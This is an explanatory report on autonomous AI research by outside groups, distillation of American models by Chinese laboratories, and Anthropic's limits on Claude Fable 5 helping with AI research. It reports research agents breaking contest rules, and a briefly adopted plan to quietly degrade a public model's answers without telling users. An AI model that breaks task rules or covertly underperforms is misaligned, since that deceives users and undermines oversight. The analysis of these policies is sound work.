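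Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has Gemini models write many variants of a program, scores them automatically and uses the best ones as the starting point for the next batch. It made one important calculation in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. DeepMind kept the code private, but within weeks of the announcement in May 2025, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve, an open version that works with any model. This let the public use a laboratory's method for automated research, though without DeepMind's chips. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenEvolve nearly matched AlphaEvolve's result on the geometry problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. OpenEvolve's total was 2.634, against AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

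### Prime Intellect's ten thousand runs

The best-documented successor from 2026 is *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, an experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models. Two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked for about two weeks on a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer and related settings but not the data or the network.

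The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. That would cost about $42,000 at $3 an hour, roughly the price of the slightly older chips that nanochat uses. The best human entry needed 2,990 steps to reach the target. Claude needed 2,930, which is 2% fewer, and GPT-5.5 needed 2,950.

Even that record relied heavily on people. When human competitors moved ahead, the agents adopted and refined their published methods. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to correct rule-breaking or stop an agent from working on one method for too long. When the staff required each idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

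The agents were also poor at judging experiments. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and may have dismissed good ideas as a result. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. In one round, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours because it repeatedly treated the work as finished and waited for instructions, while Codex never stopped. Autoresearch users had seen the reverse two months earlier, so the difference probably depends more on each version's software and training than on lasting traits of the two companies' models.

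Prime Intellect called the results a lower bound on what autonomous agents could do. In its follow-up comparison, which gave each model its own machine with eight H200s, the winning changes were again improvements to the optimizer. Agents look less capable on the benchmark summarised in Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, because it compares them with months of human progress on a similar task. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of that progress, mostly by adjusting settings.

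Newer systems may do better. In June 2026, the company Recursive reported the best results so far on nanochat, the nanoGPT contest and several tests of low-level chip code, all from one system that it had not adapted to each task (CLS, 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*). It did not name the model behind these results. The models that Prime Intellect used in the spring are well behind the best ones now on sale, so their failure to produce new ideas is a poor guide to what outsiders could do in 2027.

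### METR's search for faster discovery

If outsiders with released models were greatly speeding up AI research, public records of algorithmic progress should be improving faster. In August 2026, METR researchers Cunningham and Rush collected records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the rate of discovery had risen since about January (*How much has discovery accelerated?*).

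Reported security vulnerabilities rose sharply in two software projects. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, went from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and 15 of the 36 showed a sign of AI assistance. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, went from six to 39 by early August. Many of the new findings were minor, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited grew much more slowly.

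Cunningham and Rush thought mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found it hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but that is weak evidence of their value. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open in August (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI's own agents found the solution, so it isn't evidence of what researchers outside the laboratories can do.

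Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records for algorithms. AI had contributed to two of them, the only two that measure the training of AI models. In the nanoGPT contest, which times how fast people can train a small language model, AI had produced five records but a fairly small share of the total progress. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition task, the company Hiverge's AI system cut the record training time by about 23%, which was not exceptional by historical standards. The other five covered file compression, chess, matrix multiplication and software for planning and scheduling.

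Cunningham and Rush called the result a puzzle, because earlier in 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had beaten the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. They considered several explanations. Companies and volunteers have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI (Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use), and nobody has made a similar public effort for training algorithms. AI may also be worse at algorithms than at security. Or companies may have made the discoveries and kept them secret.

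Anthropic or OpenAI could be keeping a great deal of progress secret. University groups and hobbyists are less likely to do so, because they usually want credit for what they find. The public record is therefore a better measure of their research than of research inside the laboratories, and it showed little acceleration until August. It would still omit work by a startup or rival laboratory that used a released model and kept the results to itself. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with AI research.

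*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv had grown fastest in its AI category, but that individual papers did not seem to contain more results, whether counted by figures, tables or theorems. More papers could still mean more results in total, but they also give a laboratory more to read before it finds something useful.

### Many researchers, few chips

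Laboratories normally test ideas in stages. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas on tiny models for $10 each, the best 50 on larger models for $1,000 each, and the best five for $100,000 each. The ideas that survive go into a $100 million training run. An outside group with $60,000 could pay for the first two stages, which cost $10,000 and $50,000, but not for even one test at the third.

Academic budgets for autonomous research are in this range or below it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that redesigned neural networks on a shared cluster for ten weeks and used about 2,400 chip-hours. Prime Intellect used 14,000, nearly six times as many. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of spending, would have paid for those 14,000 chip-hours in about half a minute.

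Results from small models can be misleading as well as incomplete. In the overnight autoresearch session, halving the batch size gave the largest gain. Smaller batches allow more updates to the weights in a five-minute run, which can outweigh the extra noise in each update. A model that trains for hours or weeks may need larger batches. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a 26-layer model trained faster with the batch size doubled, because the old setting suited a 12-layer model. Copying the overnight result into a large model could therefore slow its training.

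Some outsiders are trying to use fewer chips per discovery. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) presents a system that ran more than 500 research cycles over at least 30 days. It saves money by not calling the language model while an experiment's model is training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains agents on predicted experimental results so that they need fewer real experiments. Predictions could help an agent avoid obvious failures, but they are least reliable for unusual ideas and for models much larger than any in the predictor's training data, which are the cases where outsiders most need chips.

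Outside work is still useful despite the shortage. Karpathy expects frontier laboratories to tune small models with groups of agents and then promote the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales". Outsiders can do the first step with released models. They can also explore ideas that a laboratory's managers consider unpromising, and many independent groups may try a wider variety of ideas than a thousand copies of one agent.

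### Lambert's argument about friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks that even the laboratories will gain less from automated research than the idea of recursive self-improvement suggests. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, published after autoresearch appeared, Lambert accepts that AI already speeds up research and expects very rapid progress in 2026, but doubts that each improvement will make the next one enough easier to keep progress accelerating.

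One reason is that agents do best with a single number to improve. Autoresearch suits them because Karpathy reduced the whole problem to one file and one score. A developer, by contrast, has to improve many qualities at once without damaging others, and a lower score on validation text does not guarantee a more useful product. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

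Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 80% of a research project can be divided among agents, ten agents make the project about 3.6 times as fast. A thousand make it only about five times as fast, because the remaining 20% takes as long as before. Lambert expects that remainder to be waiting for experiments and relying on the judgement of a few excellent researchers. Agents based on the same model also tend to suggest similar ideas, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day.

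Lambert's last reason is organisational. Somebody has to decide which team gets the chips, and no company is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to an automated process without supervision.

METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, so these frictions did not prevent a large speed-up. This is consistent with Lambert's view, since he expected large gains and disputes only whether they will compound. METR's judgement also applied to well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to help most. Outsiders have less of a shortage of good ideas, because separate groups supply their own judgement and choose their own problems, but each group waits longer for its experiments.

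### How outside results reach a laboratory

The clearest case of AI developers adopting a method from open research is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and others developed in 2024 while competing in the nanoGPT contest. An ordinary update to a large table of weights tends to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Muon makes the strength more even across directions, so the model also learns from patterns that have little effect on an ordinary update. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, thousands of times as many as the contest model. Moonshot trained it with Muon, which it had to modify to keep training stable at that size. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, used Muon for GLM-4.5.

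People invented Muon without autonomous agents, and neither company was quite at the frontier. The case is therefore evidence that a discovery from a hobby contest can end up in a huge model, but not that AI-generated discoveries already do. American laboratories publish less about their training methods, so they may have adopted outside work without disclosing it. Muon took about nine months to go from the contest to a released model. A laboratory would usually get outside discoveries later than those made by its own agents.

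Laboratories can also hire the people who do this research. Jordan went to work at OpenAI. In May 2026, Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) described his new job as "more or less" teaching the autoresearch method.

Under a limit on internal use, Anthropic could still have hired Karpathy, but the new team could not have used Claude for that research. Karpathy would have known what earlier experiments had found and could have designed new ones by hand. Similarly, a laboratory that buys a company gets its results, code and staff, but any research the company does afterwards with the laboratory's model counts as internal use and falls under the limit.

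Laboratories can get a continuing supply of research results from outside papers and commissioned work. In a public challenge, OpenAI named types of model design it wanted people to investigate. One participant posted *Ablation results for all 7 OpenAI-requested research architectures* while some of the experiments were still running. An early finding was that passing data through the same layers six times worked as well as 24 times, with a fraction of the compute. OpenAI didn't need to run those experiments itself, and participants in such a challenge can use any released model to help with theirs. As with training environments, a laboratory under a limit could also pay a firm to use the laboratory's model for this work, if the rule allowed it.

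A limit on internal AI use could make outside results more valuable to a laboratory. Without one, the laboratory's own agents can produce more promising small-scale ideas than it has time to test in large models, so an idea from a university has to wait behind them. A limit would reduce this backlog and leave the laboratory with the chips to test outside ideas. But human researchers would have to sort through the growing number of papers, because a strict rule would stop them from asking the laboratory's own model which ideas were worth trying.

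If a rule limits only a developer's use of its own models, the developer can still download an open-weight model and use it for autoresearch on its own chips. *Prime Agent* (2026) presents software for autonomous research lasting several days and tests it with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3, all from Chinese developers that have usually published their models' weights. A laboratory that switched to such a model could keep its agents running experiments, but they would be less capable, because the best open-weight models are some months behind its own.

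## Rival laboratories that train on the outputs of public models

The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have less access to advanced chips than their American rivals. US officials attribute much of these companies' progress to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Limiting internal use would not prevent this, because a rival needs only the access a developer sells to customers.

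Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, so it does little to advance the frontier directly. It could still change the leader's pace by giving outside researchers better models, reducing the leader's income or making it fear losing its lead. The evidence for those effects is much weaker than the evidence that distillation happens.

### How distillation works

Suppose a weak model answers 398 when asked for 17 × 24. A stronger model writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. The weak model's developer saves the question and the worked answer, then trains the weak model to predict that text one token at a time. A single example changes little, but after many thousands of them the model learns to use the same method on numbers it has never seen. The stronger model's developer sells answers like these every day, and a rival can train on them without access to the model's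 weights or code.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on answers from OpenAI's o1 model, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this method appeals to developers short of chips because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

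A developer can also have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts. The grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

A model trained only to imitate a teacher model's answers gets no examples of anything the teacher can't do. It also picks up the teacher's mistakes, and if it is much smaller, it may be unable to reproduce all of the answers it is trained on. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. A rival lab also can't collect a model's answers until the model is on sale. By the time the rival has trained and released its own model, the leading lab may have nearly finished its next one.

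A rival laboratory can surpass the public models it trains on. It can learn coding from one company's model and mathematics from another's, producing a model that is broader than either. With reinforcement learning, its model can also find solutions that the models it learned from would not have written, since recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. But a rival that overtook the leader this way would have done much of the work itself, on its own chips.

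### The accusations

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI soon began raising concerns about distillation privately. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and of disguising how it collected their models' answers. That April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. He added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve R1, though such data need not come from OpenAI.

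Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic made further accusations in a June letter and in a September report on misuse. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes the letter.

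| Anthropic's account | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 across all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | included above |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | included above |
| June 2026 | Alibaba (22 April to 5 June) | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba (May to July) | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
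| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

The September figures come from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their totals can't be added. The first period averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the second more than 1.6 million. Either the traffic grew after early June or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

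Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China. It said the companies reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over many accounts, and that it recognised the campaigns by their large volumes of repetitive prompts. It linked the traffic to each company through network addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic described these records in its February post but did not reproduce them, so outsiders have to rely on its reading of them.

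The number of exchanges does not measure the amount of training data. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding its customers' requests to Claude almost 300,000 times in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot might have kept those answers for training, but their immediate use was to serve customers.

In a joint advisory on distillation published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that it made development significantly faster and cheaper. They also wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. This is a more direct example than distillation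 of a public product speeding up a rival's research.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

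### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese officials had been more conciliatory at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

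Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Creating accounts under false identities is a separate breach. US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba case in June.

*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, gave the most specific reply from a developer. He said that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026)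 also quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed out that a model's outputs are not copyrighted.

Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, which makes the interval about five weeks. That is still too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, but it could be long enough to collect examples for the last stages of training, which need far less data. Xian's reply therefore rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out that Fable's answers were added late in training. A limited role for Fable is also consistent with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which only one distillation case involved the company's most powerful classes of model.

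### How much distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because if distillation is the main reason, chip controls look more effective than Chinese progress would suggest, and Chinese engineers deserve less credit. In February, Anthropic, which supports the controls, made the slightly weaker claim that the advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

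The agencies describe billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, which implies roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens. That is a small amount for pretraining, given that Cursor supplied trillions of tokens for Grok 4.5, but it is very large for the later stages of training, for which the Shanghai group used 10,750 examples.

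DeepSeek, the subject of the original complaint, was responsible for only about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. It might have relied on other companies' models, or used Claude in ways that Anthropic didn't detect. A few well-chosen examples can also be more useful for training than millions of routine ones.

Better evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. None of the accused companies has published such a test. Their own publications show that they distil to some extent. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models. But Chinese developers also do research that they could not have copied from a model's answers. Moonshot, for instance, had to modify the Muon optimizer before it could train Kimi K2 with it.

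The public evidence therefore suggests that distillation is more likely to be one factor among several than the main reason. It may matter more for coding agents, which Anthropic says the companies targeted most, than for the models' general abilities.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from 2024 and 2025 to show that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year. More recent estimates are mostly judgements. In spring 2026, a commentator on the website of PodRocket, a programming podcast, wrote that no open model had yet matched the version of Claude Code that had impressed programmers the previous December, and guessed that it would take 12 months or more. Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards and brought open models closer to the frontier, but it may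 not have matched Claude Code on long tasks.

Whether the gap is closing also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends a fixed amount on training compute with a leader that spends exponentially more each year. Both benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, the gap eventually closes because both models approach full marks. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is training compute. The leader can stay ahead on one such measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete.

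The gap between two models can narrow on short tasks while it widens on long ones. Suppose the leader gets each step of a job right 90% of the time and the follower 80%, and they later improve to 99% and 98%. The gap on single steps falls from ten percentage points to one. But if a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, the success rate is the single-step rate to the power of 100. At first both models almost always fail such a job, but after improving, the leader finishes 37% of them and the follower 13%. AI research consists largely of long jobs, so benchmarks of short questions probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are as research assistants.

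The gap in capability can also change while the gap in months stays the same. If the leader steadily gains two points a month, a follower six months behind trails by 12 points. At four points a month, the same delay leaves the follower 24 points behind. By slowing the leader, a limit on internal use could therefore narrow the capability gap even if the delay never shrank.

### How followers affect the leader's pace

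A laboratory that trains on the leader's outputs but stays behind does not directly raise the best capability available anywhere. Distillation therefore undercuts a limit on internal use only if it speeds up the leader or another laboratory at the frontier.

Open-weight models could speed up AI research by helping outside researchers. Many experiments require changing a model's weights, which customers of a closed model can't do. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, found that models built on Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on the sharing site Hugging Face each month in 2025. It also reported that researchers had mostly used Qwen models to study a new kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The campaign wants funding for American alternatives, but its counts of downloads and derived models are reasonable evidence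 that researchers depend on these models.

The later steps are harder to establish. Nobody has shown how much worse Qwen would be without American outputs, or how much the research done with it has sped up work at the frontier. Some of the benefit could return to the original developer. If a limit on internal use led Anthropic to switch to a Chinese open-weight model for its research, it would get back any skills that model had learned from Claude. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and Cursor has already built a commercial product, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes other American developers building on Chinese models.

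Cheaper competitors could slow the leader instead. If customers switch or demand lower prices, the leader has less money for research compute. Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). But OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and the figures are in tokens, not dollars. A customer might run millions of routine requests on a cheap model and pay more for a few difficult ones on Claude.

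Anthropic's accounts show at most a modest effect from Chinese competition. Price cuts and discounts cost it the equivalent of about 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and pressure from OpenAI and Google could explain them just as well. Revenue still grew quickly, so competition has so far at most slowed the growth of Anthropic's research budget.

The remaining effect, which policymakers discuss most, is that a close rival gives the leader a reason to hurry. The leader may then refuse a limit or look for ways around it. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark reproduces on his website the July statement by laboratory employees, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Chen and Li report that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said of AI that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

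These remarks show that people feel the pressure or find it a useful argument. No published study has measured how much faster a laboratory works when its rival is three months behind instead of nine. Anthropic's behaviour is some evidence that the pressure has limits, since the company announced its 14-day wait and a six-week delay to pretraining more than four months after Kimi K3 came out.

The argument that American companies shouldn't slow down because of Chinese competition also depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If Chinese companies advance mainly by copying American models, slowing the American leaders would slow them too, because there would be less to copy. They could narrow the gap but would have trouble getting ahead. If distillation is only one factor, they could continue on their own and might overtake a leader that stopped. So American officials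 who call distillation the main reason for China's progress have a weaker case for refusing to slow down than officials who think Chinese companies can innovate without it.

### Whether to sell the best model

The economist Parker Whitfill describes a dilemma for a developer whose model can help with AI research. Selling the model lets rivals use it for their own research and train on its answers, but a developer that keeps it in-house loses the income that would have paid for more chips.

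Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, and selling access to its new model would earn $10 billion but reduce the lead to six months. If $10 billion of chips would advance its own research by more than three months, selling leaves it further ahead than keeping the model private. If chips are so scarce that the money mostly pushes up their price, it may do better to wait. A real developer would have to guess all of these figures.

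Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in July 2026, argues that a company with a long lead should sell its models at a high price, while one with a narrow lead might do better to keep them for products that competitors can't build. It acknowledges that withdrawing the models would probably destroy the laboratories' income from selling direct access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea that week, saying of OpenAI's technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

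Anthropic came close to testing the choice when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. The company's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, although the model was off general sale for most of the second quarter. Customers kept buying the older models, so a short delay seems to have cost little. A long delay could cost much more, because competitors would eventually sell better models. The delay also gave only partial protection. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected most of its 28.8 million exchanges during those weeks, from models that were still on sale.

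A limit on internal use would give a developer more reason to release its best models to customers quickly, because it could no longer use them fully for research and withholding them would only keep them from rivals. Those rivals would then have better answers to train on while the developer's own research slowed.

A developer can compromise between selling everything and selling nothing. It can sell a smaller model or restrict how much each customer uses. It can also hide the model's full reasoning so that rivals learn less from its answers, as OpenAI has done with its reasoning models. Or it can sell its best model but block requests for help with AI research, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

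## Claude Fable 5: restricting outsiders' AI research while keeping internal use

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but limits how much it helps build frontier models. The company's own researchers still use the same underlying model for that work. A limit on internal use would restrict those researchers instead of outsiders. Anthropic's policy slightly reduces how much the public product speeds up outside research, and doesn't change the company's own research, income or user data.

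In response to the policy, Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai proposed the opposite rule, which he said would stop the frontier from advancing. The rule could slow the leading laboratory and help others catch up with it, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing.

### From a hidden limit to a visible one

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against misuse. Anthropic removed some of these from Mythos 5, which it offered only to a small number of vetted partners. When Fable 5's safeguards detected a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

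Anthropic treated requests about building frontier models differently. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on the new model's safety tests, the company disclosed that Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less well, and that users would not know. In the original passage, which Willison reproduces, Anthropic mentions three possible methods: altering a request before the model read it, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it worked, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

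Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined the model's reply to a medical researcher: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

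Anthropic reversed its decision late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8. Software developers who pay for direct access would get a refusal with a reason. On Thursday 11 June, it published a revised system card describing the new arrangement.

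In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find what gets past it, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

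The new arrangement had been in place only briefly when Anthropic suspended access to both forms of the model on 12 June, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The suspension may be why Randy Xian of Moonshot later gave 1 July as Fable's public release date.

### What the restriction covers now

The restriction still applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the restriction covers a narrow set of tasks, such as work on infrastructure for training a model across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which is newer than the model that handled them in June.

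The June examples included pretraining pipelines, the systems that feed data through the first stage of training. The current examples omit them, but neither list is complete, so Anthropic may still restrict these pipelines.

A laboratory that trains on thousands of chips needs help with all of this, while someone who runs autoresearch overnight on a single chip needs almost none of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the safeguards should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research, so most of the outside work that would continue under a limit on internal use can also continue under Anthropic's restriction.

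Even the affected customers lose only Fable's advantage over Opus on those tasks, and they can try another company's model. For a university group, that may mean an extra afternoon of debugging. A rival laboratory might lose more, because a small improvement in training software saves a lot of money on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Howard's reverse proposal

Howard proposed an alternative on 10 June, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, but people elsewhere could still use it for that purpose. Howard wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition".

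Howard does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible. The proposal is a test for those who do want to slow it. If a company has the best model and believes AI is improving dangerously fast, it can start by no longer using that model itself.

A laboratory could fail the test and still be sincere. If it thinks its rivals are less careful, it has a reason not to let them use its best research tool while it abstains. That justifies keeping the model from rivals, but not continuing to use it without restraint. Anthropic's later promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meets a small part of Howard's demand on the leader, but it doesn't meet the demand for everyone else to have access.

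The words "by definition" make sense if the frontier is the capability of the best model anywhere. Every other laboratory is behind the leader, so any progress they make is catching up. The frontier then advances only if the leader makes progress by other means or an outsider overtakes it.

The leader would still make progress using its researchers, its older models and the chips that its sales pay for. Howard's wording would even allow it to use a competitor's model. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which implies that the company was moving at about half its present pace when AI gave it much less help.

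The proposal also makes an outsider more likely to overtake the leader, because it lets rivals do research with a better model than the leader may use. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 and the nearest rival's scores 94. A laboratory gains two points a month if it can use the best model for research and one point if it can't. With no rule, the leader would reach 112 in six months. Under Howard's rule, it would reach 106, and so would the rival, which gains two points a month.

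If the rival then moves slightly ahead, it becomes the leader and has to stop using its own model for research, while the former leader may start using that model. The two laboratories keep changing places, and each spends about half its time under the restriction, so the frontier rises by about 1.5 points a month. In this example, half of the progress the rule was supposed to prevent happens anyway during the first six months, and three-quarters of it after that. The true share could be higher, because once two models are almost equal, the leader loses very little by using its rival's.

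A better defence of the proposal is that the frontier will move, but a shortage of chips will slow outsiders' research. In the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, a group with as much research labour as the leader but 1% of its computing power for experiments improves algorithms about 13% as fast. A university using the same AI model would therefore make much less progress than the laboratory that built it. Many such groups could together make substantial progress, but they would duplicate some of each other's work and could seldom test their results at full scale.

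This defence works for universities and small companies, but not for OpenAI or Google, which count as outsiders whenever Anthropic has the best model and have enough chips to make full use of it. If Howard excluded other frontier laboratories from the offer, the frontier would move more slowly, but the leader's closest competitors would lose the access that was supposed to keep the leader from getting further ahead.

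### The argument about concentrated power

Howard also argued that the leader's abstention would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance". This argument does not depend on frontier progress stopping. In the same example, suppose the leader uses its best model for its own research and bars rivals from using it for theirs. After a year, the leader is at 124 and the rival at 106, so the gap has grown from six points to 18. Under Howard's rule, the original six-point gap would close in six months.

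Stix and colleagues worried that a company could build up this kind of advantage in secret. Fable 5 shows that a company could also do so while selling its model to the public, if it withholds the use that would help competitors most. Customers would keep getting better products and might not notice that only one company could still make them.

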